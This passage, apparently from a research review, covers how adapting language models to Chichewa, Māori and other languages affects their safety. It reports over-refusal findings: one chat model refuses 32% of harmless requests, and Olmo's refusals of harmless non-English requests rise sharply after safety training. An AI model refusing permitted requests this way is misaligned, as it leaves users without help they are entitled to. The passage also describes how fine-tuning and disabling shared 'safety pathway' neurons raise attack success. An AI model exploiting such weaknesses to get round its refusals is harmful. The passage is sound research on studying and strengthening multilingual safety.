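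θ(merged) = θ(base) + α [θ(Google chat) − θ(base)] + β [θ(adapted chat) − θ(base)].

The term with α is a chat vector at reduced strength. For Chichewa, α was 0.4 and β was 0.6, the values that gave the best average across English and Chichewa tests. The table shows results on three English tests: BBQ, which measures social bias, and two that measure toxicity.

| Model | BBQ (higher is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) |
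|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, Google's chat version | 59.3 | 81.5 | 0.35 |
| Chichewa 4B, before merging | 48.7 | 42.5 | 4.79 |
| Chichewa 4B, merged | 54.3 | 77.6 | 1.44 |
| Māori 4B, before merging | 45.8 | 43.3 | 5.87 |
| Māori 4B, merged | 55.4 | 79.5 | 1.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Google's chat version | 67.4 | 86.2 | 0.21 |
| Chichewa 12B, before merging | 54.4 | 60.6 | 4.26 |
| Chichewa 12B, merged | 70.6 | 86.5 | 0.85 |
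| Māori 12B, before merging | 58.2 | 60.1 | 4.36 |
| Māori 12B, merged | 69.3 | 86.5 | 0.85 |

The unmerged models did much worse than Google's, but they started from a base model and never received Google's chat training, so the gap doesn't show that continued pretraining made them less safe. To isolate the effect of the Chichewa and Māori text, Zamir and colleagues would have needed to give the unadapted base model the same instruction tuning as the adapted models.

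Merging takes little compute and recovers much of what Google's chat training had added. In the 4B Chichewa model, it closed about 90% of the gap with Google's model on ToxiGen, 75% on RealToxicityPrompts and half on BBQ. Zamir and colleagues describe the merged models as close to Google's, which is fair for ToxiGen, and for BBQ at 12B, but on RealToxicityPrompts the merged models still scored about four times as high as Google's at both sizes. All three tests are in English, so they don't measure how the models behave in Chichewa or Māori. Zamir and colleagues doubt that merging alone can guarantee safety across languages.

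A developer who adapts a finished chat model risks weakening its existing refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test refusals in their ElChat models, so the evidence comes from fine-tuning on harmless data. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune chat models from three families on ordinary instruction data in several languages. Models could keep refusing harmful requests in English while becoming noticeably more compliant in other languages. The change had little connection to general ability, so good scores in the new language don't show that a model still refuses harmful requests. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), cites similar results from 2025 for chat models fine-tuned on new languages.

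A model may forget less of its safety behavior if it started learning that behavior in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares ordinary models, which had safety training only during instruction tuning, with models whose pretraining also included safety measures. After fine-tuning on arithmetic problems, the attack success rate nearly quadrupled in the ordinary models and barely rose in the others. Developers who adapt someone else's model can't change its original pretraining, but they can include examples of refusals in the replayed text. Replaying only English web pages probably won't preserve the model's ability to refuse.

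An older paper, *The Language Barrier* (2024), reports instead that further pretraining of a LLaMA model on multilingual text, including low-resource languages, partly reduced its harmful answers in those languages. Safety fine-tuning in low-resource languages had not helped, which the paper suggests may be because the model had seen too little of them in pretraining. So adaptation might improve safety where the base model barely understands the language and weaken it where English safety training already transfers well. None of the work described here tests this by adapting one model to both kinds of language.

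### Safety training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues tried to close the gap between languages with a large set of training examples. They made templates from English requests by replacing the words that made them harmful with labeled slots. They then translated the templates and filled the slots with harmful words, for requests the model should refuse, or harmless words, for similar requests it should answer. Some versions refer to local groups, institutions and events. The paired requests make it hard for a model to do well by refusing every request with a certain wording.

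The training set is built from 2,000 English requests and covers 44 languages. A separate test set is built from 200 requests in the existing HarmBench collection and covers 60 languages. The trained models include Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of these models had been adapted to a new language, so the results show what safety training can do for general models in many languages but not how adaptation changes refusals.

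Results for existing chat models suggest that English safety scores are a poor guide to safety in other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B answered none of the harmful requests in the original English but 13.7% of the translations. Llama 3.3 70B answered 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. A model that rarely answers harmful requests can also refuse too many harmless ones. GPT-OSS 20B almost never gave a harmful answer in any language, but it refused 32% of the matching harmless requests.

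Neuwinger and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller models on a mix in which 73.5% of the training signal came from general instruction data, 10.5% from refusals and 16% from harmless requests with ordinary answers. After that, they used preference training on pairs of the model's own answers. The table shows percentages for the original chat model, the fine-tuned model and the model after preference training.

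| Model | Harmful requests answered, not English | Harmless requests refused, not English | Harmless requests refused, English | English arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 20.8 → 10.2 → 6.2 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 10.3 → 10.3 → 10.1 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 6.4 → 6.4 → 5.8 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

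All three models became much less likely to answer harmful requests. Apertus also ended up refusing fewer harmless requests than it had at first, but Olmo went from refusing one in 37 harmless requests outside English to refusing about one in five. Olmo's English rate stayed the same, so an English test of over-refusal would have missed the increase.

Preference training lowered over-refusal mainly because most of its examples rewarded answering harmless requests. In the Apertus run, these examples made up about 91% of the 58,000 pairs, and the other 9% taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to refuse, so the preference step could be used mostly to reduce over-refusal.

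Arithmetic scores fall by 7 to 16 points by the end. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the general instruction data, which may have been worse than what the original developers used. If they are right, better instruction data could prevent much of the loss.

The measured over-refusal rate is probably an overestimate. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the labels on harmful requests but only 65% of those on harmless ones, often because a request labelled harmless seemed harmful to them. The result also depends on the test. On OR-Bench, an English test of over-refusal, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8% after training, although it fell slightly on the English requests in the table. A judge model classified around a fifth of the OR-Bench requests as harmful, but Llama was tested on the same requests before and after training, so this can't explain the rise.

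The scores for harmful answers also depend on the judge. Two other judge models rechecked about 2,500 replies to harmful requests, and their verdicts matched the main judge's on 71% and 74% of them. Both judges' scores also showed that training made Apertus and Llama safer. But on the HarmBench requests, one judge's scores reversed the finding that Apertus was less safe in translation than in English, so small differences between languages aren't reliable.

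### Languages left out of safety training

Sixteen of the test languages never appeared in the safety training data. The table gives the average percentage of translated harmful requests that each model answered, before training and after both steps.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
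| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

The held-out languages improved almost as much as the trained ones, which is good evidence that refusals transfer. But the held-out average for Apertus includes two languages in which it still answered 7% and 10% of harmful requests. Without them, the average would be 1.4%, close to the figure for trained languages. Because transfer worked poorly in a few languages, a developer adapting a model to one language needs a result for that language.

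More training can make a model less safe in a language. In one of the trained languages, Olmo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The original rate was one of the model's lowest, perhaps because it couldn't write a usable answer in that language. If so, continued pretraining could cause a similar rise, because it improves a model's command of a language much more than a round of fine-tuning does.

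When Neuwinger and colleagues gave the Apertus base model the same training as the chat model, it answered 1.5% of harmful requests and refused 7.7% of harmless ones outside English, compared with 1.4% and 6.3% for the chat model. A developer who has adapted a base model can therefore include safety examples in the ordinary instruction tuning and doesn't need to start from a model that already refuses.

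### Whether languages share the parts that produce refusals

If refusals transfer through shared representations, disabling the parts that English refusals use should also weaken refusals in other languages. Miao and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for neurons that contributed strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to answering ordinary ones. They then linked such neurons across neighboring layers if they tended to be active together or if changing one affected the other. They call these links safety pathways. The pathways that a language ℓ shares with English are

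P*(ℓ) = P(ℓ) ∩ P(English).

On translated harmful requests from AdvBench, disabling the shared pathways raised attack success from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3. Disabling the same number of random pathways changed attack success by only 0.2 points. This is stronger evidence than similar hidden states, because it shows that refusals in other languages depend on some of the same parts of the network as refusals in English.

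The pathways probably don't form a self-contained system, though. In Qwen3, disabling all of a language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised attack success to 82.7%, a smaller increase than disabling the shared ones alone caused. If each pathway added to the tendency to refuse, disabling more of them should have raised attack success at least as much.

Miao and colleagues also used the pathways to improve safety. They trained Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on English harmful requests with safe replies, along with translations of both. The update changed only the weights tied to English safety pathways:

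θ(new) = θ(old) − η (m ⊙ ∇L),

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the safe replies, and m is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all others. The method trained 0.46% to 0.71% of each model. These are general chat models, not language adaptations. The table shows attack success in percent on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, averaged over languages.

| Model | Before training | Random pathways trained | All weights trained | LoRA | English safety pathways trained |
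|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 8.3 |

Miao and colleagues conclude that which weights are trained matters more than how many. The Qwen3 results clearly support this, because only training the chosen pathways produced a large improvement. In Llama, however, training random pathways gave about 85% of the improvement that the chosen ones did, so most of it came from the examples themselves. In Gemma, LoRA did just as well without any search for pathways.

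The method also does little harm to general ability. Llama's score on multilingual arithmetic rose from 40.7% to 40.9%, and its score on multilingual exam questions fell from 51.9% to 51.4%. Keeping the changes small would be especially useful after adaptation, when a developer wants to add refusals without undoing what the model has learned about the new language.

Refusals also transferred to languages outside the training data. For each of five languages, Miao and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma on all the others and tested it on the one left out. Average attack success on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Gemma already refused most harmful requests in these languages, so the same transfer may be harder to get in a language the base model handles poorly.

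### Knowing a culture and endorsing its values

Refusal rates are weak evidence of the opinions a model expresses. Tests of cultural knowledge don't measure those opinions either, because a model can describe a custom accurately without favoring it. The adapted models that did better on Takase and Honda's culture tests gave more accurate answers about Japan, but they didn't necessarily express attitudes that are common there.

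A model may also know the answer to a cultural question and decline to give it. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 base and chat models, none of which were language adaptations. Fifteen of them refused the most sensitive cultural questions more often than less sensitive ones. But when models did answer the most sensitive questions, chat models averaged 0.66 on the paper's accuracy measure and base models averaged 0.48. A test that counts refusals as wrong answers would therefore underestimate what the chat models know.

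To measure stated values, researchers can give a model the questions from a public survey and compare its answers with those of the people surveyed. The comparison should cover the full distribution of answers. If 60% of respondents agree with a statement and 40% disagree, a model that always agrees matches the majority but not the population. Researchers also need to reword the questions and reorder the options, since adapted models can favor one answer regardless of the question.

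Even a clear change in stated values could have several causes, and the Chichewa model is an example where they are hard to separate. Only a third of its pretraining mix was originally in Chichewa, and a language model had rewritten that part. Another third was English educational text translated into Chichewa, and the rest was English. Much of the instruction data was also translated, from English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Italian. If this model gave different opinions from Gemma's, they could come from Malawian writers, the model that rewrote their text, or whoever wrote the chat examples that were translated.

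Four models would be enough to separate these influences. A developer would give the base model and the adapted model the same instruction data A, then repeat this with different instruction data B. If V is the closeness of a model's answers to the survey,

effect of the corpus = V(adapted, A) − V(base, A), and
effect of the instructions = V(base, B) − V(base, A).

Repeating the corpus comparison with B would show whether the corpus's effect depends on the instruction data. Opinions that stay the same in all four models probably come from the base model. Asking every question in both languages would show whether adaptation changed the model's opinions in general or only those it expresses in the target language.

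The instruction data may well have the largest effect, because they teach the model how to respond when asked for its opinion. If so, a developer could pretrain on a large native corpus and still get an assistant that expresses the opinions of the people who wrote its translated chat examples. Refusals have a similar problem, since translated safety data carry over the original writers' idea of what is harmful. Zamir and colleagues therefore recommend combining carefully adapted English safety data with new data that come from speakers of the language and reflect local norms.
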